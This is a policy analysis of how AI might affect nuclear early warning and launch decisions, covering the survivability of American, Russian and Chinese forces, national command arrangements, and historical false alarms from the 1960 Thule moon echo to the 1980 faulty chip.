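Officials and outside analysts differ on how quickly AI is being adopted for nuclear missions. Kimball quoted STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Yet the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they describe a department more interested in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts could be right, because STRATCOM's commander was talking about interpreting large streams of data, which a headquarters does every day, even when no missile has been launched. Scharre and Depp do mention progress in one part of nuclear command, the protection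 of its networks against cyberattack.

### How AI could give the president more time

Faster processing can start the president's decision time earlier, but the missile's flight time determines when it ends. In Blair's sequence, a satellite detects the launch at about minute one, so detecting a land-based missile sooner would gain little time. Suppose that software let the warning teams report at minute two instead of minute four and halved the one-minute briefing. If the steps in between took no longer than before, the president would have nine and a half minutes to decide instead of seven. For a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, he would have about two and a half minutes instead of none.

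These assumptions are optimistic. Much of the time between the first report and the briefing is spent reaching the president and his advisers, and better analysis does not shorten that. It would not bring radar confirmation sooner either, because radars cannot detect a missile until it comes into view. The DIU is prepared to pay for displaying data two or three seconds faster, but that saving matters far more to a crew firing interceptors than to a president.

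AI could probably help more by stopping false alarms before they reach him. Agahi describes two methods besides Northrop Grumman's tracking software:

- Software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with signatures from earlier launches, and so give operators another reason to believe or doubt the warning.
- It could also watch the sensors themselves for unusual readings that suggest a fault. Agahi considers this especially useful because equipment failures caused several past nuclear false alarms.

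Both would reduce Ford's Type B risk, the risk of an accidental or mistaken launch, without making any weapon slower to fire, so they should appeal to people who defend prompt launch. The sensor check also requires little knowledge of enemy weapons. Engineers can learn what a failing radar looks like from years of ordinary operation, whereas nobody has data on a real nuclear attack.

### How AI could cost time or judgement

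Falcone and colleagues also raised the lack of such data as a problem, along with software that hides the raw data and operators who come to trust the software too much. Agahi adds that software may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military knowledge needed to decide whether it is a threat. A test launch and the first shot of a war can look alike in satellite data. Agahi also cites work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on the danger that AI assessments will influence leaders without reflecting important information or doubts.

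Filtering out false tracks could even increase the number that reach the president. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false tracks and operators miss one in 1,000, so one gets through. If new software removes 900 of them but operators miss one in 50 of the rest, two get through. These numbers are only illustrative, and operators would have to become more than ten times as likely to miss a false track before the software increased the number that get through. But their accuracy is likely to decline somewhat even if they stay alert, because the false tracks that the software fails to remove will tend to be the ones that look most like missiles.

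Fusion could weaken the check that dual phenomenology provides. If the same software processes the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, a fault in it could make the two appear to agree. If the software also used intelligence reports, a report that an enemy is preparing to attack might raise the confidence it assigns to a weak signal, and officers might then take the alert as independent confirmation of the report. The Soviet VRYAN program showed how selected intelligence could reinforce what analysts already feared.

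A confidence score could help officers see such weaknesses, and the DIU has asked for one with each alert. However, ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon also wants high-confidence notifications of objects that are close together, even when the data are degraded. Good software might sometimes provide these by drawing on other sources, but poor data should often lower confidence. A company competing for a contract has a reason to show that its product gives firm answers, and STRATCOM's demand for "unambiguous" warning of an attack on North America creates similar pressure for certainty.

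Agahi uses a strike in the Iran war to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike, on 28 February 2026, hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The comparison with nuclear warning is loose, since planners choosing a target can usually take longer than officers watching a missile track. If anything, the difference makes the example more worrying, because warning teams would have less chance to discover that their data were wrong.

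Efforts to gain speed may also remove people who could have delayed a report. Kimball quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government in 2021, as saying that the data armed forces use to find and hit targets now pass from a sensor to a weapon through "a series of humans". The commission expected AI to automate some of these steps and presented this as an improvement, which it may be for conventional targets. In nuclear warning, though, each of those people might notice a mistake. Kimball fears that a faster tempo will weaken human oversight of both the main decisions and the plans behind them.

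Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A state that expects its rival to act sooner may use the time AI saves to respond sooner itself. Liao also concedes that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. The critics' case therefore rests mostly on known weaknesses of software and people. No state has disclosed a nuclear false alarm caused by modern machine learning, though states disclose few false alarms of any kind.

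### Why armed forces may hold back

Some former officials doubt that the American military has much reason to put AI into nuclear decisions. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, and Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* why the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, although Russia may need one. Vaddi recalls that people in the nuclear field used to ask why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems, such as delayed modernisation programmes.

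Under the "always/never" requirement, a commander has little to gain from software whose errors are hard to predict, which is another reason for caution. The United States also has submarines that can retaliate after an attack, so it does not need a machine to respond within seconds.

These are good reasons to expect that people will keep making the launch decision, but weaker reasons to expect restraint in using AI for warning, where commanders have too much data and a tool can be useful without controlling any weapon. The Pentagon could introduce such a tool as an ordinary software upgrade, without any official having to propose giving AI a part in a nuclear decision.

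### What governments have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step but think much work remains. The agreement does not restrict the software that produces a warning or prepares the options for that decision.

In its 2022 posture review, the Biden administration made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. "Informing" could cover early warning, but the promise did not specify what the human must be able to see or do. It is unclear whether the American promise still stands, since the Pentagon now relies on the 2018 review.

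Congress put part of the principle into law in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The act states, as American policy, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. It focuses mainly on what happens after the president has decided. A stricter bill, which Senator Markey and several House members introduced in 2023, would have banned spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass that bill, which also dealt with launching weapons rather than with warning.

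In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Those systems include the warning sensors, so the resolution covered more than the launch decision. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, and the United States and Russia voted against this one.

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments said they would start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two leaders agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

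Later that month Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would be much wider than the 2024 agreement, because it is not limited to nuclear weapons or to launching them. But according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included it, and "involved" could mean anything from checking the evidence to pressing a button. Liao thinks that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

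### Keeping the launch decision but losing the power to question a warning

Suppose a fusion system reports an attack with high confidence. The operator can see the confidence score but not the data behind it, so he has no basis for calling it wrong and passes it on. NORAD's commander receives the same result from every warning team, because they all use the same software, and he reports high confidence. The president asks whether the radars agree, and an adviser reads the answer from the fused display. The president chooses an option and orders a launch.

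People made every formal decision in this example, and nothing in it would violate the 2024 agreement, but nobody could have discovered a mistake. The person who receives a false alarm can stop it only if he has some evidence besides the alarm, enough time to consider it, and permission to act on his doubts. For the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, that evidence included the suspicious pattern of the reported launches. A rule that a human must approve the launch does not provide the evidence, the time or the permission.

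The president would still have the legal power to wait, but he would find it harder to use if the system gave him only a confidence figure. If he knows that one satellite has reported a launch and no radar has confirmed it, he has a reason to wait. With only a figure of 97 per cent, he does not know what further evidence to wait for. The figure may also be less reliable than it seems, because engineers can check a weather forecaster's 97 per cent against thousands of past forecasts but cannot check a forecast of nuclear attack that way.

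### Safeguards for the people who handle warnings

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear planner suggests several for the most dangerous uses of AI: records that show how a system reached its result, thorough testing before use, a legal power to shut the system down, and dual control wherever the harm would be irreversible. He would also ban AI-directed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. Records and testing would mostly help to find faults before a crisis or explain them afterwards, since nobody can read an audit trail in seven minutes. Dual control could help during an alarm, but only if the second person has a different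 source of information.

Access to the raw data would provide one. Each warning post could keep the original readings on display, with at least one person trained to read them without the software. Stating the uncertainty would also help, provided that the display shows the reasons for the score. A commander can learn more from "Satellite only, no radar track, sensor fault possible" than from a percentage. These two rules are inferences from the critics' arguments, as is a third, more demanding one.

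Under the third rule, AI could prompt a delay but never speed up a response. If software found signs of a faulty sensor, the duty officer would have to wait for a second source before reporting high confidence. If it rated the warning as credible, the officers would still have to complete every current check. The software could then prevent a mistaken launch but could not rush officers into one. In a real attack, an enemy who could imitate a sensor fault might use it to hold up the response. Limiting each delay to a minute or two and letting NORAD's commander override it would reduce that danger. The rule would also give up most of the time that supporters hope to gain from faster processing, leaving only the benefit of fewer false alarms.

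Fail-safe reviews examine the whole system for ways it could produce an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. An outside panel under Jeane Kirkpatrick carried out the first American review between 1990 and 1992, and the Navy later added coded locks to its submarine missiles. In the defence act for 2022, Congress required another independent review, which covered nuclear weapons, their command system and the warning sensors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged every nuclear state to do the same. Each state can review its own forces without revealing secrets to a rival or waiting for a treaty. But a review examines the system as it stands, and developers may update machine-learning software many times a year. A new version could bring back a fault that had been removed through the review, so officials would need to repeat at least part of the review after each major change.

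The planned US-Chinese incident channel could help if an AI fault in one country alarmed the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the two governments must first make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Military warning systems would need similar arrangements, and neither government has said the channel will cover them. During an alarm, a leader would also have to decide within minutes whether to believe the country that appeared to be attacking.

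## Whether forces and leaders would survive a delay

Better software might give a president a few more minutes to decide, but a president who waits until the warheads land must respond with whatever survives. A response requires weapons, communication links to them, and a living person with the authority to give the order. These face very different dangers, since a submarine can hide for weeks but the White House is in a known location. Supporters of prompt launch tend to cite the most exposed parts of the system, while supporters of delay tend to cite the best hidden parts.

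### How many silo missiles would survive

Montoya and Kemp, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles, running each simulation 10,000 times. In three of the attacks, Russia aimed one, two or three warheads at every silo. In the fourth, it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, carrying nearly 1,400 warheads. On average, 205 missiles survived the smallest attack and 102 the largest, give or take nine. Montoya's earlier study, *No Winning Moves* (2021), found that 132 to 225 would survive an attack in which Russia also struck refineries, ports and the power grid.

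Montoya and Kemp deliberately favoured Russia. They assumed that every missile worked and that no explosion disrupted the warheads arriving behind it. But they had to rely on published figures for the accuracy of Russian missiles and the strength of American silos, and small changes in these figures make a large difference. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo:

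chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR, the lethal radius, is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. CEP, the circular error probable, is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If the two are equal, a warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo, roughly the result of Montoya and Kemp's smallest attack. Halving the CEP would raise the chance to 94 per cent.

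Snyder calculates that the large warhead on Russia's SS-18 missile would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying a silo, assuming an accuracy of 120 metres. If every Russian warhead performed that well, an attack with one per silo would leave about four American missiles. If one warhead in five failed to arrive, about 83 missiles would survive an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 17 would survive an attack with two. It is not publicly known whether Russian missiles are this accurate, though Snyder expects that some are. How much pressure the silos can withstand is also uncertain. Snyder's estimate of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch matches the one that Scientific American (1983) printed four decades earlier.

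Montoya and Kemp argue that even 102 missiles would be enough, because a Russian attack would also leave fewer targets to hit. By their count, 300 of the 400 American missiles would have to cover Russian silos and the bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out attack the Russian silos would be empty, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover the targets assigned to those 100. This leaves almost no margin for missiles that fail, and Russia might hold some of its own back, but the United States would not have to retaliate with silo missiles alone.

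In their reply in War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther, who had earlier proposed an American dead hand, and Derek Williams accept that destroying the silos would take more than Russia's entire land-based missile force at its current size. But they object that a known delay would let Russia attack with fewer warheads. Russia could fire once, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and fire again only at those. If each warhead had a 50 per cent chance of destroying its silo, firing twice at all 400 silos would take 800 warheads and leave about 100 missiles. Checking which silos had survived before firing again would leave the same number of missiles but take about 600 warheads.

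The objection is sound for a delay of several hours. It is weaker if the president waits only for the first explosions, because the second wave would arrive about half an hour later and the president could launch the surviving missiles before then. Lowther and Williams also expect Russia to deploy more warheads than the New START treaty allowed. Outsiders would have trouble checking the number. Inspections under the treaty had already been stopped for more than three years when the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) complained that nobody could be certain of Russian compliance.

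Non-nuclear weapons may eventually threaten the silos as well. Snyder calculates that a cruise missile like the American Tomahawk, accurate to three metres, would have a 98 per cent chance of destroying a missile in an American silo. He doubts that Russia or China has enough of these weapons yet to attack the whole force, but expects that they will. A president who waits for a nuclear explosion before responding could then lose the silos to a non-nuclear attack.

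### What submarines and mobile missiles add

Montoya and Kemp add about 1,000 warheads on submarines to the surviving silo missiles. They appear to count the whole fleet, although Lowther and Williams point out that only some submarines are at sea and that those in port are easy targets. Even if only a third of the warheads were at sea, more than 300 would survive, more than survived in the silos in any of the four simulations. Bombers add less in a surprise attack because they have not stood on daily nuclear alert since 1991. In a crisis, the United States could send more submarines to sea and disperse the bombers.

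Lowther and Williams worry that underwater drones, better sonar and faster analysis of satellite data are making submarines easier to find. But they concede that a submarine is survivable once it is in its deep-ocean patrol area, and Montoya and Kemp know of no evidence that this is changing. The newest official findings mainly concern ships and aircraft. A US Defense Intelligence Agency report from October 2026 counted more than 510 Chinese reconnaissance satellites, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons*. Those in low orbit can image any place on Earth within 30 minutes, and the satellites together have made it easier for China to follow American aircraft carriers. But ordinary satellite cameras cannot see a submarine deep under water.

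A missile on a truck is easier to find than a submarine, but if satellites took images every half-hour, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres between them. An attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once and track them until its warheads arrived. *A Stable Nuclear Future* describes how AI might help with this, but notes that even a small chance of one weapon surviving could deter an attack.

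In November 2026 the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found growing concern that the United States could use AI to locate and destroy China's missiles, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The studies suggest that some Chinese experts no longer take the survival of mobile or hidden missiles for granted, though they do not show that AI can already find such missiles.

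### Leaders and communications

Destroying the American nuclear force would take well over a thousand warheads, and the submarines at sea would still remain. Killing the people who could order the force to fire might take five warheads, or ten to allow for failures. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, list the likely targets as the White House, the Pentagon, the air base near Washington that houses the president's aircraft, STRATCOM's headquarters near Omaha, and a bunker north of Washington.

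Wright and Fetter examine how an enemy might attack Washington and Omaha with almost no warning. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it has circled the Earth. Warning satellites would detect the rocket, but officers might mistake it for a satellite launch. The first sign of an attack could then be the firing of the small engine that pushes the warhead out of orbit. With one disguised rocket, Wright and Fetter calculate that the explosions would follow this signal by at most 7.3 to 8.8 minutes. With two rockets launched hours apart, the warheads would land 2.7 to 5.4 minutes after the engines fired.

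Prompt launch would not help in such an attack, because in Blair's sequence STRATCOM's commander does not finish briefing the president until minute ten. The United States could protect its ability to retaliate only through arrangements that do not depend on those ten minutes, such as keeping a successor away from Washington.

The attack would also be very risky. Countries normally announce satellite launches at least two days ahead, which makes it hard to stage one at short notice. The warheads would absorb 1.6 to 2 times as much heat as on an ordinary flight. Neither Russia nor China is known to have tested long-range missiles on similar low paths, though the Soviet Union tested orbital weapons in the 1960s. Wright and Fetter think a leader would consider such an attack only if he believed an American nuclear strike was already likely.

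A 1987 study by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, was more reassuring. He counted 2,307 American command, communication and warning sites, 143 of them top-priority. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarises Carter's finding that the Soviet Union could not prevent retaliation, because "self-directed" parts of the force would survive and respond, even if late. But units can direct themselves only if someone has authorised them to. If Blair is right that President Clinton withdrew pre-delegation around 1993, Carter's conclusion now depends much more on whether a president or legal successor survives and can reach the forces.

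Communication with submarines is a particular concern because submerged submarines, though hard to destroy, are also hard to contact. The Navy relies partly on aircraft to relay orders to them, and Wright and Fetter name the aircraft's Oklahoma base as a possible extra target. Satellites are also vulnerable. According to The Vanguard USA, China already has ground-based lasers that can damage satellites in low orbits, and by the late 2020s it may have stronger ones that reach higher. Losing the warning satellites would also undermine prompt launch, because officers could no longer compare data from two kinds of sensor.

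In the minutes after a warning, the president may not have time both to choose a response and to reach safety. An order to be carried out later would ease this problem, since the president could give it quickly and then leave.

### Russia

Russia has fewer places to hide its weapons. Montoya and Kemp count 126 silos, seven bases for mobile missiles, three for bombers and two for missile submarines. If the mobile missiles and submarines were at their bases when an attack came, about 300 American warheads could target the entire force. Snyder recounts that around 2000, Russian experts told an American official that the United States could destroy 90 per cent of Russia's strategic arsenal by combining nuclear and precision conventional weapons.

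A surprised Russian leader therefore has more reason than an American one to launch on warning. But Montoya's 2021 thesis suggests that a few days' notice matters more than launching a few minutes sooner. She estimated that Russia's response to an American first strike would kill or injure about 70 million Americans if Russia had strategic warning, which usually means signs of danger early enough to disperse its forces. Without that warning, the response would kill or injure about 8 million, which would probably still deter most leaders. Russia could therefore reduce its need to launch quickly by sending out mobile missiles and submarines early in a crisis, though American officers might mistake this for preparation to attack.

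### China's early-warning counterstrike

For about half a century, China planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. According to Defence24's *Launch on warning*, China kept around 200 warheads, stored them apart from their missiles and promised never to use them first. Early warning had little value because a few extra minutes would not change the response. Leaders would have had time to learn who had attacked them and with what, if they and enough weapons survived.

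China is preparing to be able to launch its missiles before enemy warheads land, which it calls an early-warning counterstrike. The Pentagon described this as an aspiration in 2019 but reported in 2023 that China was putting it into practice. Defence24 cites a July 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who concluded that China had assembled the sensors, ready missiles and command chain it needs to do this. China has three to five warning satellites and at least seven large radars, and it keeps some of its missiles on continuous alert.

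The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's armed forces, published in December 2025, called their build-up "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Many in Washington think China is racing to match the United States. *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) argues from Chinese sources that the force has always grown or changed with its leaders' view of their main adversary, now the United States.

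A larger arsenal would by itself make waiting safer, because more weapons would survive an attack. But China is also adopting early-warning counterstrike, which gives leaders less time to decide, and its warning network has few satellites. Chinese analysts say China needs more sensors to confirm an attack. Losing even one satellite could blind the system, and leaders who had learned to expect a warning might mistake the outage for the start of an attack.

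### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan each have fewer than 200 warheads by most estimates, and a missile can travel between them in well under ten minutes. Neither could detect, confirm and answer an attack in that time with any confidence, so both rely mainly on hiding, moving and dispersing their weapons.

India's government announced in January 2003 that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister could authorise nuclear use. A second council, under the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its orders. India also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a chemical or biological attack, and said it had arranged alternative chains of command for retaliation. These arrangements suit a slow response, but they require at least one civilian with the authority to order nuclear use to survive an attack on New Delhi.

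Pakistan gives the decision to a National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, also chaired by the prime minister. Officers have more influence there because a military-run secretariat manages the weapons. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 also created a commander of strategic forces, an army officer whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. It built short-range missiles to stop an Indian ground invasion, and they would have to be so close to the fighting that Indian troops might overrun them. In a war, commanders might therefore press for advance permission to use them. Neither country has published enough to show who could act if the capital were destroyed.

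Across these countries, vulnerable weapons create pressure to decide quickly, while vulnerable leaders create pressure to let someone else decide. The Soviet Union had both problems, and it combined plans to launch on warning with Perimeter. Britain's submarines are hidden, so only its leaders are vulnerable, which is why it has the prime minister's letters.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called the same problem between states "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

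Survivable weapons weaken this fear. Suppose a leader puts his loss at 60 if he starts a war and 100 if his opponent does. If he thinks the chance of an attack is p, his expected loss from waiting is 100p, so striking first looks better once p exceeds 60 per cent. If the opponent's weapons would survive his strike, his loss from starting the war might rise to 95, and he would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking first looked better. Each leader's estimate of p also depends on what he thinks the other expects, so reassuring one helps to reassure both.

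A known willingness to wait lowers p, because the opponent has less reason to fear a launch caused by a false alarm. It may also reduce the retaliation an opponent would face after striking first, if the strike would destroy weapons that a faster state would have fired. Falcone and colleagues stress the first effect, and Lowther and Williams the second. The United States could retaliate with extreme force from its warheads at sea whatever happened to its silos, so its willingness to wait should reassure an opponent more than it tempts one to attack. That holds only if the opponent believes that someone would survive to order the response. Announcing a delay would be riskier for a state with exposed weapons and no submarines.

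China is the closest historical test. It kept a small, slow force for decades, and nobody attacked it. This is weak evidence, since its rivals may not have wanted to attack anyway, but it shows that a known delay does not always lead to an attack. China's recent change shows how beliefs about a rival's speed can matter as much as its actual speed. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision process to 90 seconds or less. Blair's sequence makes this doubtful, but Chinese leaders who believed it would have a reason to speed up their own decisions, and American officers would then have to plan for a faster China.

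### What would settle the question

The United States could measure much of what the two sides dispute, and its armed forces have probably measured some of it already.

| Unknown | Useful measurement or disclosure | Result that would favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Silo survival | An official range of surviving missiles, with the assumed accuracy and failure rates | Dozens survive even if Russian missiles are highly accurate |
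| Submarine survival | The minimum number at sea, and exercises in which the Navy hunts its own submarines | Searchers rarely find one and cannot track several at once |
| Survival of someone entitled to order a response | Timed drills without notice for the president and successors | At least one is always out of reach of a sudden attack |
| Communications | Tests with satellites and main command posts switched off | Orders and cancellations still reach the submarines |

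The last two rows matter most, because published estimates already make it likely that several hundred American warheads would survive. STRATCOM measures the reliability of individual radio links, but no published figure shows how often a president or successor could give an order after the capital was destroyed. Publishing a poor result would help an enemy, so the government could let an independent panel see the data and release only the panel's conclusion.

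Such tests would not reveal what Russian or Chinese planners believe about American forces. Direct talks could help, especially if each side explained which of the other's weapons it feared most. Wright and Fetter also suggest banning the tests a country would need to trust its orbital weapons. Other states could probably detect a violation, and without the tests, a country would be less confident that a surprise attack on the leaders would succeed.

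## What officers, scientists and officials did in false alarms

Whether a state can safely wait also depends on how people behave when a warning arrives. No state has received a correct warning of a nuclear missile attack, so the evidence comes from false alarms, and all the known ones ended without a launch. The declassified records and the participants' own recollections don't fully support either the popular accounts, which often credit one man with preventing a war, or the official accounts, which credit the system.

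### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, registered what looked like a large missile attack. The radar was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which gave about fifteen minutes' notice before warheads would land. The radar had detected echoes from the rising moon. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from a missile a few thousand kilometres away returns within a few hundredths of a second. The moon's echo took about two and a half seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the computer matched the echo with a recent pulse and calculated that the object was within missile range.

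NORAD's commander was travelling, so the warning went to his Canadian deputy, Air Marshal Roy Slemon. Journalists reported soon afterwards that the equipment rated an attack as almost certain, and that Slemon asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on the United States that day very unlikely. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a secret 1975 study, supports the outline of this story, in which the radar caught echoes from the moon and people quickly understood that the report was false. The evidence for Slemon's question comes from the journalists. If their account is accurate, he used political evidence that no radar fault could have affected.

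### A solar storm that looked like jamming, 1967

On 23 May 1967, radio noise disrupted the same warning system, which by then had radars in Alaska, Greenland and England. Commanders thought the noise was Soviet jamming, which they regarded as a potential act of war. Israel and its neighbours were two weeks from war, and the fighting in Vietnam was escalating. If an attack was coming, SAC had less than fifteen minutes to get its bombers airborne, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

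The radar noise came from the sun. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016), in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, reconstruct the event from scientific data and participants' memories. Astronomers measured the largest solar radio burst they had yet seen at 606 megahertz. Nobody was measuring solar noise at 440 megahertz, where the radars worked, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the noise was extreme there too. The sun was low in the sky and in view of all three radar sites, and the Greenland radar pointed almost straight at it. The sun had therefore made radars in different countries fail at the same time, and a commander could easily have mistaken this for a coordinated attack.

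The Air Force staffed a solar forecasting centre day and night inside NORAD's mountain headquarters. Colonel C. K. Anderson ran it, and Major Donald Sherry and Captain Lee Snyder were among his forecasters. They used reports from solar observatories to persuade senior NORAD officers that the sun was a likely cause. NORAD passed the explanation to SAC and the Pentagon, and the bombers that crews had prepared for take-off stayed on the ground.

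*1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war*, the American Geophysical Union's press release about the research, says the United States avoided "a potential nuclear weapon exchange", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The evidence is mainly a 1995 presentation by an Air Force specialist, tributes to Anderson after his death in 2015, and participants' recollections. No detailed accounts survive from the bomber bases, and Knipp told EARTH Magazine only that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway.

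Knipp and colleagues worry that the storm would have made bombers hard to recall, and note that crews were trained to complete their mission unless clearly recalled. But an order to take off was not an order to attack. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1980) explained after a later alarm that bombers could not fly past a "failsafe" line in the far north without a direct presidential order. Launching them would still have been provocative, and the Soviet Union might have responded.

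### Two alarms in the autumn of 1979

In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference about it at four in the morning on 3 October. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system", and that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The predicted impact point was 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

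Under the procedure, the duty officer at the NMCC should then have started a "NUCFLASH" call to bring in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered making the call but held back. No second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom did not criticise him. He told Brzezinski that Brzezinski and President Carter could have been connected instantly, but would have had only uncertain data. This is an unusually clear record of an officer delaying a nuclear warning that he was supposed to pass on.

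On 9 November a much larger attack appeared on the displays at NORAD, SAC and the NMCC. Staff were using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow entered the live warning display. After four months of tests, investigators still could not reproduce the failure. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in a letter published by the National Security Archive that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. According to the Archive, the popular story that someone loaded the wrong training tape is a distortion. That story, which UPI (2019) repeats in part, also puts the alarm at 3 a.m., but newspapers at the time put it in the middle of the morning in Washington.

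Defence Secretary Harold Brown sent Carter a top-secret explanation of the NORAD false alarm, which Odom forwarded through Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the NMCC had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack, as did NORAD's staff at about the same time. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. The radars and satellites were working, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites showed no launches. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

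Other sources differ on the timing, and one differs on the result. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline also gives eight minutes, but in it NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway", which contradicts both Brown and the foundation and is probably an error.

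By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the flying command post meant for the president had taken off without him. Kimball (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists also write that American bomber and missile forces went on full or highest alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no American nuclear force had gone on higher alert. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but his secret reports the following year describe bomber crews starting their engines, so he does not seem to have hidden such things from Carter.

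### The faulty chip, 1980

The next alarms came from a small computer that put NORAD's data into messages for the other command posts. Normally the messages contained zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In May and June 1980 a fault replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the alternate command centre's showed 9,000, and nobody acted on either.

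The fault returned at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 minutes | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
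| 12 minutes | The NMCC's display begins to show 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a conference |
| 32 minutes | The NMCC ends the threat assessment conference |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's staff telephoned NORAD almost at once, and NORAD's staff replied that they saw no missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers changed in ways that no real attack would produce. At one point the NMCC's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

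The precautions continued for a time after the doubts began. SAC's duty controller had the engines started under standing instructions, and SAC's commander later ordered the crews to shut them down but stay aboard. The president's command aircraft taxied into position before the NMCC's watch officer told its crew to wait, according to a White House fact sheet that the National Security Archive published. Another command aircraft, in the Pacific, prepared for take-off because the NMCC had called a threat assessment conference. It took off after NORAD confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

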